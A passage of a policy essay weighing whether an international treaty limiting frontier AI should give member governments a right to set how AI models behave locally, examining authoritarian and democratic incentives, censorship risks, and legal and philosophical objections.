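A government with its own developers can in principle control everything their models output. Russia's main developers are the state-controlled bank Sber, Yandex, T-Bank and the telecoms company MTS. All four depend on the state's goodwill, but their models rank outside the top ten even on Russian-language leaderboards, as Kuteynikov and Popovets report. Hardware is a large part of the problem. In 2024, Russia's imports of graphics processors and other AI-related chips were 84% below their level before the 2022 invasion, not counting some shipments through third countries, according to the Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell ‘sovereign AI’ abroad. Here’s what it’s really selling* (2026).

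Russia hasn't got the political answers it wants either. *Sovereign Intelligence*, published by the Ukrainian advocacy outlet Ukraine Crisis Media Center, describes Russian models that avoid questions about Crimea or the killings in Bucha. Russian officials still accuse these models of liberal bias because they don't assert that the occupied regions are Russian. It is evidently easier to train a model to refuse than to argue the government's case.

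Chinese models are far more capable, but their restrictions are also imprecise. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models with requests that differed only in the country concerned or the kind of political activity. Chinese models refused more requests about China than about foreign or fictional places. They were especially likely to refuse to help organize collective action, even peaceful action in support of the government. But they also refused some requests for mild criticism that posed little risk of protest, and the strictest models weren't the hardest to trick. Developers working under a treaty right would probably face the same difficulties.

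### Altering an open-weight model

Most autocracies have no developer that can train a good model from scratch, but they can modify a published one. Yandex built YandexGPT 5 Pro on weights from Qwen, a family of Chinese models, and T-Bank and MTS have built on later versions of Qwen. The government gets nearly as much control as it would have over a domestic model, because the original developer can't refuse the changes or withdraw the copy. It may also get some Chinese censorship with the weights, since Liu and colleagues found the extra refusals about China in open-weight models too.

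How much a censor gives up by using open-weight models depends on how far they trail the leading closed ones. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It scored 337 on an index that combines many tests, against 368 for the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2. Raschka (2026) calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that a closed model had first reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model was 177 days behind.

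Three months is near the low end of the estimates. Epoch AI, a research organization, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found a lag of about eight months when it tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. On the tests DeepSeek chose, the lag had appeared to be two months. CAISI included questions that are not public, which are harder for a developer to prepare a model for. On CAISI's scale, the strongest American model it tested had roughly 12 times DeepSeek's odds of solving a given task. The gap may now be smaller than eight months because stronger open-weight models have come out since, but it may be larger than three months if Kimi does worse on unfamiliar questions.

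The lag also varies with the task. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) puts it at six to seven months for hacking and related skills. For everyday work it may hardly matter. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), a report from an organization that favors open models, estimates that open and closed models can both do tasks that would take a person less than eight hours. Censors mainly worry about chatbots that answer citizens' questions, help with homework and explain official forms, and a model from last summer does all of that well. Security services may badly want the newest model for cyber operations, but a right to set how AI answers the public would not give them access to it.

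Running the model is a bigger obstacle for poor countries. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the model has 3 trillion parameters. Even at four bits per parameter, just loading it takes 1.5 terabytes of memory. A ministry could afford the servers for its own staff, but serving a whole population takes a data center full of advanced chips. The state could rent that capacity abroad and again depend on a foreign supplier, or it could use a smaller, weaker model.

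The treaty might take this alternative away. The gap is this small because Chinese companies publish their best weights, and governments that agreed to limit frontier AI would have good reason to stop them, since nobody can recall a published model. Mozilla reports that the US government debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. If a treaty imposed one, censors would have to rely on aging models, and the right would become more valuable to them with each new generation of closed models. So an estimate of v based on today's gap holds only if the treaty lets companies keep publishing weights.

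### Commercial deals

A government gives up no capability by making a deal with a leading developer. The main example is the planned Emirati version of ChatGPT, but the United Arab Emirates (UAE) had unusual bargaining power. MGX, an investment firm backed by G42, bought OpenAI shares in October 2025, and Albergotti reports that OpenAI's chief executive was seeking another $50 billion during the negotiations. Few autocracies have that much money, and even the UAE has to work within OpenAI's limits on localization.

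Governments with less to offer may turn to Russia. In June 2026 Sber's first deputy chief executive, Alexander Vedyakhin, said the bank was targeting countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania that want their own AI but can't afford to build it. He admitted the first systems might be slower and less advanced than the best foreign models, but promised lower prices and local adaptation. The Atlantic Council warns that a buyer could ask for a system that suppresses opposition content or reports users who ask sensitive questions. It adds that Russia's law doesn't settle whether buyers would get a copy of the model or only a service run from Russia, or who could suspend it.

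### What a treaty could add

None of these options gives a government both the best available model and full political control over it. A treaty could, but only if it allowed more control than OpenAI's current terms do, because governments can already use national law to require disclosed omissions from any developer that wants to operate in their market.

A treaty could also bind developers that now refuse governments' requests to change how their AI behaves locally. That would matter most to governments of countries that the main American chatbots don't serve, and of countries whose markets are too small for a developer to bother with special rules.

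Authoritarian governments might also gain protection against losing the service. OpenAI cut off developers in China in July 2024, and in September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud and AI services for an Israeli military unit after press reports that the unit used them for mass surveillance. An autocracy that runs its schools and ministries on an American model has to expect a similar cutoff after a crackdown or a dispute with Washington. A treaty would make cutting off the service a breach of an international obligation, though the frontier state could still do it.

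The one benefit authoritarian governments could get only from a treaty is international recognition of their right to set local AI behavior. *The rise of AI sovereignty* (Asmolov, 2026) describes "AI sovereignty" as an idea that authoritarian governments may use to shape the rules for AI worldwide, and a treaty right would write a version of that idea into international law. Russia and China were already filtering the internet when they sought similar recognition at the Dubai telecommunications conference, which suggests that they value recognition for its own sake. It is unknown how much they would give up for it.

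### Which governments might change their decision

No one has made this offer to a government, so the following judgments are inferences from what each government has done and could lose.

China would gain the least. Its capable developers must already follow the party line, and because it would negotiate as a frontier state, it would give up far more than it could gain from local control. Recognition might please its leaders, but they seem unlikely to limit frontier AI in exchange for it.

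Russia wants AI that runs in Russian-owned data centers, and its government would hardly trust an American company to tell citizens about the war in Ukraine. The right therefore seems less valuable to Russia than its weak models and its officials' preference for foreign ones would suggest. Access to chips or relief from sanctions would probably do more to bring Russia into the treaty, but the right provides neither. Iran's leaders, who have just fought the United States and kept their population offline for three months, seem even less likely to sign in order to get a supervised American chatbot.

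The Gulf monarchies are the authoritarian governments most likely to gain from the right. They want leading models and good relations with Washington, and they have the capital and energy to build very large data centers. The UAE has tried for years to develop models that reflect its culture, so promising not to build frontier AI would mean giving up some of its ambitions, though not an existing industry. A permanent right would also be more secure than a contract with OpenAI. Still, the UAE already gets much of what it wants through commercial deals, and it depends on American chips. If only treaty members could get those chips, it would probably join even without the right. The right could be decisive if the UAE expected to get the chips and models without joining, and if the treaty let it change the models' behavior more than OpenAI does.

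Poorer autocracies have the worst alternatives for controlling local AI behavior, so the right could help them more than anyone else. They also have almost no prospect of building frontier AI, so they would give up almost nothing by joining the treaty. A little money or access to chips should be enough to persuade them to sign even without the right, which would then affect what their citizens read but not whether their governments join.

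The autocracies that would give up the most by joining the treaty tend to have good substitutes for the right to set local AI behavior, while those without substitutes have little to give up. The right therefore seems likely to change few autocracies' decisions about joining. This makes the objection that it would mainly attract authoritarian governments weaker than their desire for censorship suggests, but it also makes the right less useful as an incentive. Offering it might bring in one Gulf monarchy while also giving the right to dozens of poorer autocracies that would have joined anyway.

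## Would democracies that forgo frontier AI value the right?

If the right would change few authoritarian governments' decisions, its usefulness as an inducement depends mainly on democracies. In the four-state example, the capable democracy valued the right at 1 and stayed out, but that value was taken from the objection's premise. Democracies' requests, spending and laws give some idea of whether it is realistic.

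### Whose restraint matters

A treaty gains nothing when a state that could never have built frontier AI promises not to. No state outside the United States and China has frontier AI yet. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) uses the threshold in California's frontier AI law, 10^26 training operations. By that test, none of the twenty jurisdictions hosted a frontier developer on July 30, 2026, though Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada were borderline cases.

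Computing power is a large part of the problem. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from Oxford, puts the United States' share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75%, China's at 15% and the European Union's at 5%. The US and Chinese figures are based on Epoch AI's May 2025 count of large chip clusters. A newer estimate based on customs records, in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, is that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. That leaves about 18% for everyone else, compared with 10% in the older count, but the methods differ too much to show a trend. Five American companies also own about 71% of the total, so some of the chips in other countries belong to them.

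The table lists the nine other states with perhaps the best prospects. The planned sites come from Epoch AI's 2025 list, which rates the plans as likely but gives only rough guesses of their computing power. Developers measure such sites by electricity use, in gigawatts (GW).

| State | Freedom House rating | Computing capacity | Leading developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Free | 1 GW campus planned for 2028 | Mistral |
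| United Kingdom | Free | Public supercomputer with about 5,400 AI chips | Google DeepMind (American-owned) |
| Japan | Free | Public supercomputer with about 6,100 AI chips | Preferred Networks, SoftBank |
| South Korea | Free | No large site known to be running in mid-2026; 3 GW planned for 2028 | LG, Naver |
| Canada | Free | C$2 billion public program, announced in 2024 | Cohere |
| Israel | Free | Commercial site with about 4,000 AI chips | AI21 Labs |
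| India | Partly Free | 1 GW site planned for 2027 | Sarvam AI |
| United Arab Emirates | Not Free | 5 GW campus planned with American companies | G42, Technology Innovation Institute |
| Saudi Arabia | Not Free | 1.5 GW site planned for 2031; 0.5 GW for 2030 | Humain |

Six of the nine are "Free", so most of the restraint that a treaty could secure outside the two leading states would come from democracies. The Gulf states have some of the largest plans, and the UAE can carry out its own quickly. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that a large data center there takes about 22 months from approval to running chips, compared with 34 in Britain and 40 in South Korea. These estimates don't account for the war with Iran.

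### What the democracies would give up

None of these democracies is likely to reach the frontier alone. Abecassis and colleagues project that the computing cluster for a leading model will cost about $21 billion by 2028, up from $3 billion in 2025. They doubt that any single middle power could keep up that spending for model after model, and propose that several middle powers build frontier AI together, pooling chips, data and researchers. By their count, 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China.

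In an interview with Reed (2026), Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, estimated that such a project would cost a group of allied democracies $500 billion over four years and use about 3 million of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips. That sum is attainable, since America's biggest technology companies will spend $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026 alone. The chips are harder to get. At Epoch AI's conversion rate, 3 million of them equal about 7.5 million of the older H100 chips, or more than two fifths of the world total of 17.1 million given in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

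Leicht thinks the project probably won't happen. Finance ministries would have to borrow for a venture with no clear customers, and the United States could stop it by withholding chips or the AI coding tools that engineers now depend on. It could also retaliate in other areas, such as tariffs or intelligence sharing.

What a democracy loses by forgoing frontier AI (c in the joining rule) therefore depends on whether it believes in a joint project. If it doesn't, it gives up very little, and ordinary benefits such as chips and access to models may be enough to persuade it to sign. If it does, the treaty would forbid the project it is counting on for independence, and control over a foreign chatbot's answers is a poor substitute. The right could therefore change a democracy's decision only if its position is between these two.

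### What they ask for

Most advice to middle powers is about keeping access to the best models. Leicht wants them to import frontier AI under long-term agreements, backed by governments, in which they host data centers and get guaranteed use of models in return. He describes three dangers for an importer, and each has its own remedy:

- The supplier may raise prices or sell a weaker version. The importer should avoid depending on one company.
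- The supplier may ration computing power when it runs short. The importer should buy from providers in several places.
- The supplier's government may cut off access altogether. The importer should keep some secure data centers of its own, and an allied developer such as Mistral to fall back on.

None of these dangers concerns the content of the model's outputs. Leicht accepts national models only as a small part of a country's strategy, because a government that has paid for one may push its firms and ministries to use an inferior product. He would rather middle powers gain leverage by supplying things the American AI industry needs.

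Events in June 2026 explain the emphasis on access. Anthropic had just opened Mythos, then its most advanced model, to institutions in fifteen partner countries. Less than two weeks later, the US government ordered it to cut off all foreign users of Mythos and of Fable, a more limited public version. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026) recounts that the government also barred OpenAI from releasing a new model, then lifted both restrictions. Winter-Levy describes strategies that include building national models, pooling resources, controlling a bottleneck in the supply chain and adopting AI faster. A country with its own model would control how it behaves, but Winter-Levy's strategies do not include asking foreign developers for that control.

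The Oxford proposal pays more attention to behavior. Abecassis and colleagues name five ways in which a frontier state could exploit countries that depend on its models: stealing data, restricting service, withholding the best capabilities, embedding its values in the models and dictating terms of trade. They explain that choices about training data, rewarded behavior and cultural norms carry over into every application built on a model, and that citizens can't opt out of a tax office or school that runs on such a model. A right to set local behavior would address the embedded values but none of the other four dangers. The main benefit the proposal offers members is guaranteed, cheap access.

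### What governments have said and paid for

Governments mention AI behavior in their plans more often than the strategists do, nearly always in terms of language and culture. In January 2025, India's technology minister announced a national model that would suit Indian languages, culture and circumstances. In August 2025, South Korea chose five teams to build models meant to reach 95% of the performance of leading foreign ones, with strong Korean as a central selling point. Switzerland's public model, Apertus, came out in September 2025 with training data in Swiss German and Romansh. Britain's January 2025 plan and Canada's public spending were mostly about computing power, data and homegrown companies.

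A United Nations scientific panel takes a similar view. In November it advised countries to consider adapting open-weight models and developing models in "culturally relevant languages", according to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026). It also said that a modest budget is enough to adapt a language model using rented computing power and carefully chosen local data.

Spending is a better guide than speeches to how much governments care. The European Union backs OpenEuroLLM, a project to build open models in all its official languages, with a total budget of about €37 million. Abecassis and colleagues report that it has committed more than €20 billion to AI data centers, over 500 times as much. The gap exaggerates the difference in priority, because data centers are more expensive and the language project also uses public supercomputers, but it is still hard to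 argue that language comes first. Even computing power gets less money than the rhetoric suggests. The World Economic Forum's *What does it take to build a competitive sovereign AI ecosystem?* (2026) counts more than 60 national AI strategies, only a handful of them backed by dedicated spending on sovereign computing.

In this small selection, democracies often want AI that knows their language and culture, but seldom mention the power to decide what it says about politics. They mostly expect to get what they want by building or adapting models themselves. Estonia, which had ChatGPT reshaped into a tutor, is an exception. Other democracies might do the same if a treaty made it easier, but none seems to have asked for such a treaty right.

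### What twenty jurisdictions have put into law

The laws of middle powers could suggest that they don't care much about controlling AI. Schwab and colleagues searched the laws, guidance and strategies of twenty jurisdictions, counting the EU as one, for provisions on general-purpose AI in four areas: assessment of large-scale risks, evaluation of models, prohibitions and the monitoring of breaches, and reporting of serious incidents. Only one of the jurisdictions, the UAE, is rated "Not Free". Sixteen had provisions in at least three of the areas, but only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. Only the EU legally required developers to evaluate their models.

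The study covers rules against risk and deliberately leaves out local language, skills and industrial policy, which its introduction calls the more pressing half of the question for many governments. A skeptic could still conclude that governments which barely use the powers they have wouldn't give anything up for another, but a country could have no law on model evaluation and still care a great deal about how a chatbot speaks Welsh.

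The study also excludes court rulings and most laws that don't single out AI. Italy's 2023 order against ChatGPT, for example, rested on general data protection law. Weak rules may also reflect weak bargaining power. Schwab and colleagues describe middle powers as governing models from companies they "cannot license or tax". A government that expects a developer to ignore its rules or leave may not bother to legislate, but it could still value a treaty that obliged the developer to comply. The low share of binding rules is therefore consistent with governments valuing the right a little or a lot.

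### Why a democracy might want it

Language is the least controversial reason for a democracy to want the right. A developer earns little from speakers of Icelandic or Māori, so it has little reason to fix its model's grammar in those languages or teach it which form of address a doctor should use. A treaty could require the developer to do this work. The right's value is limited, though, because a rule can't create the text that a model needs for training, and the UN panel's advice suggests that many countries could adapt an open-weight model instead. The right would help mainly where people use the leading foreign chatbot regardless of what their government offers.

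The ability to enforce existing law is probably worth more, especially to small markets with little leverage over developers. Even the EU faces political retaliation for enforcing its rules on American companies. In December 2025 the US State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had helped write the EU's rules for online platforms, from entering the country, along with four campaigners against online hate and disinformation. It accused them of pressing American platforms to censor. A treaty in which the United States accepted other members' rules for AI would, in principle, protect European regulators from such retaliation. But the dispute suggests that the United States would be reluctant to agree to one.

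Developers can also comply with foreign rules without changing what users see. Schwab and colleagues cite an argument that AI differs in this way from data protection, where European law led companies to rebuild their systems worldwide. On this view, an AI company can sell the same model everywhere and just give European customers more paperwork. Other researchers disagree because Europe's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for safety measures in the model itself. If the first view is correct, a treaty right to set local AI behavior would give democracies control that their own laws often fail to provide.

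Democracies could also use the right in elections. In 2026 Brazil's electoral court adopted a binding rule on synthetic campaign material, but it applies to whoever distributes the material, not to the developer of the model that made it. With a right to set local behavior, an electoral authority could require every chatbot to send users who ask about polling places to an official page, or to refuse to imitate a candidate's voice.

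Some democracies also fear that a foreign power will influence their citizens through its models. Taiwan fears this from China, but it would have trouble using the right because China would almost certainly refuse to let it join a treaty as a state. In other democracies, the right would do more about open bias than about hidden influence. A government can order a developer to describe a disputed border correctly, but it would have to find a hidden slant before ordering its removal. That would require access to test the model, which a right to give instructions doesn't automatically include.

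### Sovereignty in the model specification

Democracies that worry about foreign influence might benefit more from a different promise, the sovereignty clause that Patell and Guest propose for American model specifications. The clause is meant to reassure rivals, but it could cover allies too. It would extend pledges the United States has already made, for example in the UN Charter. They think the clause would be a useful signal even if Americans could easily get around it, and that procedures making it hard to remove would strengthen the signal.

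The more ambitious version would make every American model refuse to help violate another country's sovereignty. Even if training could reliably produce such refusals, other states would have to confirm that the known models comply and that no secret ones exist. Anyone who has a model's parameters can also cheaply train its refusals away.

Patell and Guest also argue that a promise made today may not hold once AI has made the United States far more powerful, or once different people run its government. A treaty right to set local AI behavior has the same weakness.

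A sovereignty clause could ban using a model to mislead a democracy's voters on behalf of a foreign government. The rule would be the same everywhere, so no ministry would have to write instructions for its own citizens' chatbots. But China and Russia use the word "sovereignty" to cover control over information, and they might claim that an accurate answer about their rulers violates the clause.

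### What a constitution allows

A treaty can make a foreign developer follow a government's instructions, but the government is still bound by its own constitution. The constitutions of Germany, Japan and South Korea prohibit censorship. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, a restriction on speech must have a basis in law, serve a legitimate aim and be necessary in a democratic society.

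Courts enforce these limits even when the aim is popular. In June 2020 France's Constitutional Council struck down most of a law that would have made platforms remove obviously hateful posts within 24 hours. In September 2024 the Bombay High Court struck down a rule allowing an Indian government unit to label online claims about the government's work as false. Germany's Constitutional Court ruled in 2014 that politicians and officials may fill no more than a third of the seats on the supervisory bodies of ZDF, a public broadcaster. A German ministry that dictated what the country's most popular chatbot says about the opposition would have little chance in that court.

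These limits apply mainly to political speech. A democracy could still set many rules on language, privacy, consumer protection and children, and make choices about the AI it buys for its own schools. It would therefore value the right mostly for these milder uses, and would lose much less than a government that censors if the right excluded political speech.

The American constitution could also be an obstacle. A developer ordered to change its model's answers at a foreign government's request could sue, arguing that those answers are its speech. It is far from certain that American courts would agree, but a democracy deciding whether to give up frontier AI would have to consider that they might block the right it was promised.

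### The next government

A democratic government that gains power over AI output has to expect its rivals to inherit that power. After Poland's Law and Justice party won the 2015 election, it brought public television under its control. After the party lost power in 2023, the new government replaced the broadcaster's management within days, and Law and Justice protested.

Control over a chatbot's political answers is worth less to a party that expects to lose office at times. Suppose this power benefits a party by 3 when it is in office and harms it by 2 when its rivals are. A party that expects to govern 60% of the time values the power at 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 2, which is 1. A ruler who is 95% sure of staying in office values it at 2.75. The numbers are invented, but the ruler would value the power more with any benefit and harm of this kind.

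The calculation matters much less for milder content. A chatbot that writes good Estonian and knows the local tenancy law is useful whichever party governs Estonia. Parties fight over language in some places, such as Catalonia, but most parties would not regret giving their successors the power to correct a model's grammar.

### More pressing needs

Even a democracy that wants the right may have more urgent things to bargain for. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) describes middle powers as anxious about their cybersecurity after recent advances in AI models. A country whose hospitals and power grid face AI-assisted attacks needs the best defensive models immediately, and would be very unlikely to trade them for control over an AI's tone or content.

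Countries may find it hard to accept being kept behind. Harithas (2025), writing about US chip export rules, predicted that ambitious, well-funded countries would resent being held a generation behind the frontier and depending on Washington's goodwill. A treaty that forbade countries to build frontier models would invite the same resentment, especially if they also lacked guaranteed access to models built elsewhere. Leicht warns American exporters that allies may try to build their own models unless they are offered secure supply, fair prices and protection against a cutoff.

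In the four-state example, the capable democracy was 4 short of joining even with the right. A credible guarantee of access would raise b, the value of everything else in the treaty, and could plausibly close much of that gap. Judging by what these governments ask for and spend, it would be optimistic to expect a well-designed right to double v from 1 to 2.

### Which democracies might change their decision

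Small democracies such as Estonia and Iceland would probably value the right most for their size, because developers have the least commercial reason to serve their languages. But they cannot realistically build frontier AI, so they would probably join for the treaty's other benefits.

India may value the right more than any other capable democracy. Its constitution lists 22 languages, and its government has repeatedly tried to influence what AI and online platforms say. But India also refused to join the NPT, which it saw as permanently dividing the world into states that may have nuclear weapons and states that may not. It would see an AI treaty that reserved frontier models for two countries in much the same way, and local control over chatbots would not remove that objection. France cares strongly about its language and led the campaign for a cultural convention, but it would give up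 more than most countries by forgoing frontier AI because it has Mistral.

The democracies most likely to value the right are those that already lean toward joining and need to persuade their parliaments. Japan signed the NPT in 1970 but ratified it only in 1976, after negotiating inspection terms comparable to those of Western Europe. The terms were worth far less to Japan than a bomb, but they answered the complaint that it was accepting second-class status. A guarantee that foreign AI will respect local language and law could similarly help the Japanese or Canadian government answer critics who say it has surrendered control. This would fit Neumayer's finding that liberal democracies attach more qualifications to human rights treaties. But those critics would first ask what happens if the United States cuts off access again, since the right would be worthless if nobody in the country could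 use the model.

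## Would granting the right legitimize repression?

Even if the right changed no government's decision about joining, authoritarian governments that signed for other reasons would still receive it. The objection that this would legitimize repression concerns what those governments would gain and what their citizens would lose. It combines three charges that need different evidence. The recognition charge is that a treaty would treat censorship as a sovereign right. The complicity charge is that developers and other member states would help carry out the censorship. The spread charge is that restrictions written for one country would reach users in others.

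### Pogge on what recognition gives a ruler

The philosopher Thomas Pogge argues that international recognition of a government has large material effects. Other states accept whichever group controls most of the armed force in a country as its government, regardless of how it took power or how it rules. They then let that group sell the country's natural resources, borrow in the country's name, sign treaties that bind its people and buy weapons with public money.

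Pogge contrasts a junta that sells a country's oil with a gang that overpowers the guards at a warehouse and sells the goods. The gang's buyer possesses the goods but doesn't own them, whereas the junta's buyer becomes the legal owner of the oil, and courts and police in every other country will protect that ownership. The proceeds pay for the soldiers who keep the junta in power, and the prospect of such income encourages further coups. Pogge's main example is Nigeria, which military strongmen had ruled for 28 of the previous 36 years. He also cites two economists who found that democracies were less likely to survive where natural resources made up more of the economy.

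Censorship orders today resemble the gang's goods. Vietnam can block a chatbot or punish its developer's local staff, but American courts have no duty to make the developer obey. Under the treaty, the United States would have to require its developers to apply Vietnam's rules to users there. The bargain would also benefit foreign governments and the local ruler while harming the population, a feature Pogge objects to.

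The comparison is weaker on consequences. Pogge's evidence about coups has no obvious parallel, because oil revenue can pay for an army and a chatbot that avoids criticizing the president brings in no money. Controlling information helps rulers by making opposition harder to organize, but most authoritarian rulers already have a good deal of that control. The people they rule would also gain something from an AI treaty if frontier AI is as dangerous as the treaty's supporters believe.

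A government can't answer the charge by saying that it signed voluntarily. Pogge notes that Nigeria joined the World Trade Organization under the dictator Sani Abacha, and denies that a ruler who governs by force can consent for the people he oppresses. He adds that people can't waive freedom of expression even for themselves. Someone may promise to keep silent, but no court will enforce that promise where human rights are respected.

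### Rawls on tolerating nonliberal societies

John Rawls makes the best-known case for toleration in *The Law of Peoples* (1999), which asks how liberal democracies should treat illiberal societies. He calls such a society "decent" if it has no aggressive aims, secures a short list of human rights and genuinely consults all its social groups. His invented example is Kazanistan, where only Muslims can hold high office but people of other faiths can worship without fear. Rawls holds that liberal governments should treat a decent society as an equal, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls*. They should neither criticize it for being illiberal nor offer it incentives to change, since either could cause resentment and be counterproductive.

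Rawls's list of human rights includes subsistence, security, personal property and some liberty of conscience, but not a general right to free expression. He still requires a decent government to allow protests, reply to them conscientiously and let people emigrate. These requirements limit the rules that Kazanistan, his imagined Muslim country, could set for a chatbot. It could ask for a model that treats Islam as the favored religion and declines to mock any faith. If it had the model refuse to help citizens write protest leaflets, it would be suppressing the dissent that Rawls requires it to hear.

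Most governments that want political censorship would fail this test. China, Vietnam and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) imprison people for peaceful dissent. Rawls's argument therefore supports giving nonliberal societies a say over language, religion and custom, but offers little support for bans on criticizing the government.

The right would also require more of liberal states than toleration does. A democracy can tolerate Kazanistan's press law by imposing no sanctions and dealing with Kazanistan's government as an equal. If the democracy orders its own companies to build Kazanistan's rules into their products, it is actively helping, and Rawls's reasons for leaving decent societies alone don't obviously require that. Some critics think Rawls already tolerates too much, because individuals suffer under an illiberal government and respect for their society does little for them. On that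 view, even Kazanistan's milder rules would need a justification that its dissenters could accept.

### Do treaties make repressive governments look respectable?

The closest evidence on whether recognition helps repressive governments comes from human rights treaties. Emilie Hafner-Burton, Kiyoteru Tsutsui and John Meyer argued in 2008 that such governments join these treaties readily because membership makes them look respectable and places few burdens on them. But data on which governments joined can't show that joining improved anyone's opinion of them. The data could also fit Vreeland's account, in which dictators sign as a concession to opposition parties, or Hollyer and Rosendorff's, in which they sign to show that they intend to stay in power.

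Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2005) found that many governments had ratified human rights treaties for show and that repression sometimes got worse afterward, but practices tended to improve in countries with strong links to international human rights organizations. Neumayer (2005), in *Do international human rights treaties improve respect for human rights?*, similarly found that whether ratification helped usually depended on the country. Improvement was more likely in more democratic countries and in those whose citizens took part in more international nongovernmental organizations. In very autocratic countries with weak civil society, ratification had no effect or was sometimes associated with more violations.

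These studies make it doubtful that signing a treaty restrains the most repressive governments. They can't establish that the treaties caused the extra violations, since a government may sign just as it is preparing a crackdown.

Simmons is more hopeful about countries between the extremes, where a treaty can put an issue on the legislature's agenda, give lawyers something to cite in court, and encourage people to organize around a right their government has accepted. This can work even if the government signed insincerely, but it requires courts or organizations with some independence.

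Human rights treaties give rights to citizens, so critics can cite them against a government that signed for show. A right to set local AI behavior would belong to the government, so a minister could cite the treaty to defend a censored chatbot, and critics might find nothing in it to support their objections.

In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a political agreement between the Cold War blocs, the Soviet Union accepted language on human rights in return for Western acceptance of Europe's postwar borders. Soviet newspapers published the text, and in 1976 dissidents in Moscow founded a group to monitor whether their government was complying. The authorities imprisoned or exiled most of the members, and the group disbanded in 1982. By then, activists in Czechoslovakia had also used the agreement against their government, and Western diplomats were regularly raising such cases. The Soviet government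 got the recognition it wanted, but it also gave its critics a new argument.

The UNESCO convention on cultural expressions could help measure the effect of recognition. A researcher could count how often officials in China, Cuba and Belarus have cited it to defend censorship, and how often critics have cited its clause on human rights. If officials rarely cite it, recognition probably adds little to what they would do anyway. A survey experiment could test whether people object less to a censored answer after learning that a treaty permits it.

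### Could the right lawfully cover bans on political criticism?

Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the freedom to seek, receive and share information and ideas of all kinds, across borders and through any medium. It therefore protects people who read a chatbot's answers as well as people who publish their own views. A government may restrict this freedom only by law and only where necessary to protect other people's rights or reputations, national security, public order, public health or morals.

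The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the covenant, explained these limits in its General Comment 34 of 2011. The comment isn't binding, but courts and governments give it considerable weight. In it, the committee places particularly high value on open debate about public figures and holds that insulting them does not by itself justify punishment. The committee also expresses concern about laws against insulting a monarch (lèse-majesté) or showing disrespect for authority, and tells states not to prohibit criticism of institutions such as the army. The Oversight Board concludes that laws penalizing criticism of the government are incompatible with the covenant.

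Many milder rules would pass the test. Barring sexual role-play with minors protects the rights of others, and a narrow rule against invented accusations protects reputations. A rule requiring models to refuse every joke about the president would fail, because sparing officials from ridicule isn't a permitted purpose.

An AI treaty could not free the covenant's parties from these duties. Vietnam and Thailand owe them to every other party, so an agreement with only the United States and some other states would leave the duties in force. A ban on criticizing the government would still violate the covenant, whether Vietnam's police or an American developer enforced it.

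However, several governments that want political control aren't bound by the covenant. The UAE and Saudi Arabia have never joined, and China signed in 1998 but has not ratified. Lawyers can argue that customary international law protects free expression everywhere, but what that law requires is much less certain. Article 19 therefore gives a clearer answer for parties such as Vietnam than for the Gulf monarchies, which have more to gain from the right.

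Simply telling developers to obey local law would cause trouble in democracies too, because a developer that applied every law could censor more than the country's police do. The Oversight Board cites UNESCO's finding that defamation remains a crime in 160 countries, and notes that many countries do not actively enforce such laws. A British act of 1848 still appears to make it a crime to call in print for abolishing the monarchy, though prosecutors haven't used it for more than a century.

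### Who would share the blame?

A state that knowingly helps another break international law shares responsibility if the act would also be unlawful for the helper. The International Court of Justice treated this rule as customary law in 2007. The United States and Vietnam both belong to the covenant, so the United States could share responsibility for violating it if it ordered its developers to apply Vietnamese bans on criticism. Giving the UAE the same help looks much the same morally, but it would be harder to challenge legally because the UAE can't violate a covenant it never joined.

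Companies have separate responsibilities under the nonbinding UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Under Principle 19, a company's response to a harm should depend on whether it causes the harm, contributes to it or is only linked to it through a business relationship, and on how much leverage it has. If a developer trains a model to refuse requests for criticism because a ministry asked it to, it contributes directly to the harm. If a customer adds the refusals, the developer may only be linked to the harm, but it should still use any leverage it has, such as the terms of the contract.

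Under Principle 23, companies facing laws that conflict with human rights should comply with the law while seeking ways to honor human rights principles as far as they can. A Just Security article applies the same idea to "sovereign AI" and argues that companies should not put localization ahead of human rights, particularly when they work for governments with a record of digital repression.

A treaty right would make it harder for companies to refuse a government's requests. A developer can now refuse a ministry's request and accept the risk of being blocked in that country. If its own government required it to comply, refusal would be illegal at home as well, and even withdrawing from the market might breach the treaty. The company's executives could then truthfully say they had no choice. Responsibility would move to the government that agreed to the treaty, but users would be no freer.

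### Would users be worse off without it?

Defenders of the right can reply that users might otherwise get something worse. Google made this argument for the censored search engine it ran in China from 2006 to 2010, which told users when it had removed results. In 2008 the researcher Nart Villeneuve compared the search engines available in China and found that Baidu, the main Chinese one, censored more than Google. When Google left, its Chinese users lost the less restrictive of the two.

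Foreign companies don't always censor less, though. In 2023 the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, compared Baidu with Microsoft's Bing. Baidu had more censorship rules, but Bing's political rules were broader and affected more search results.

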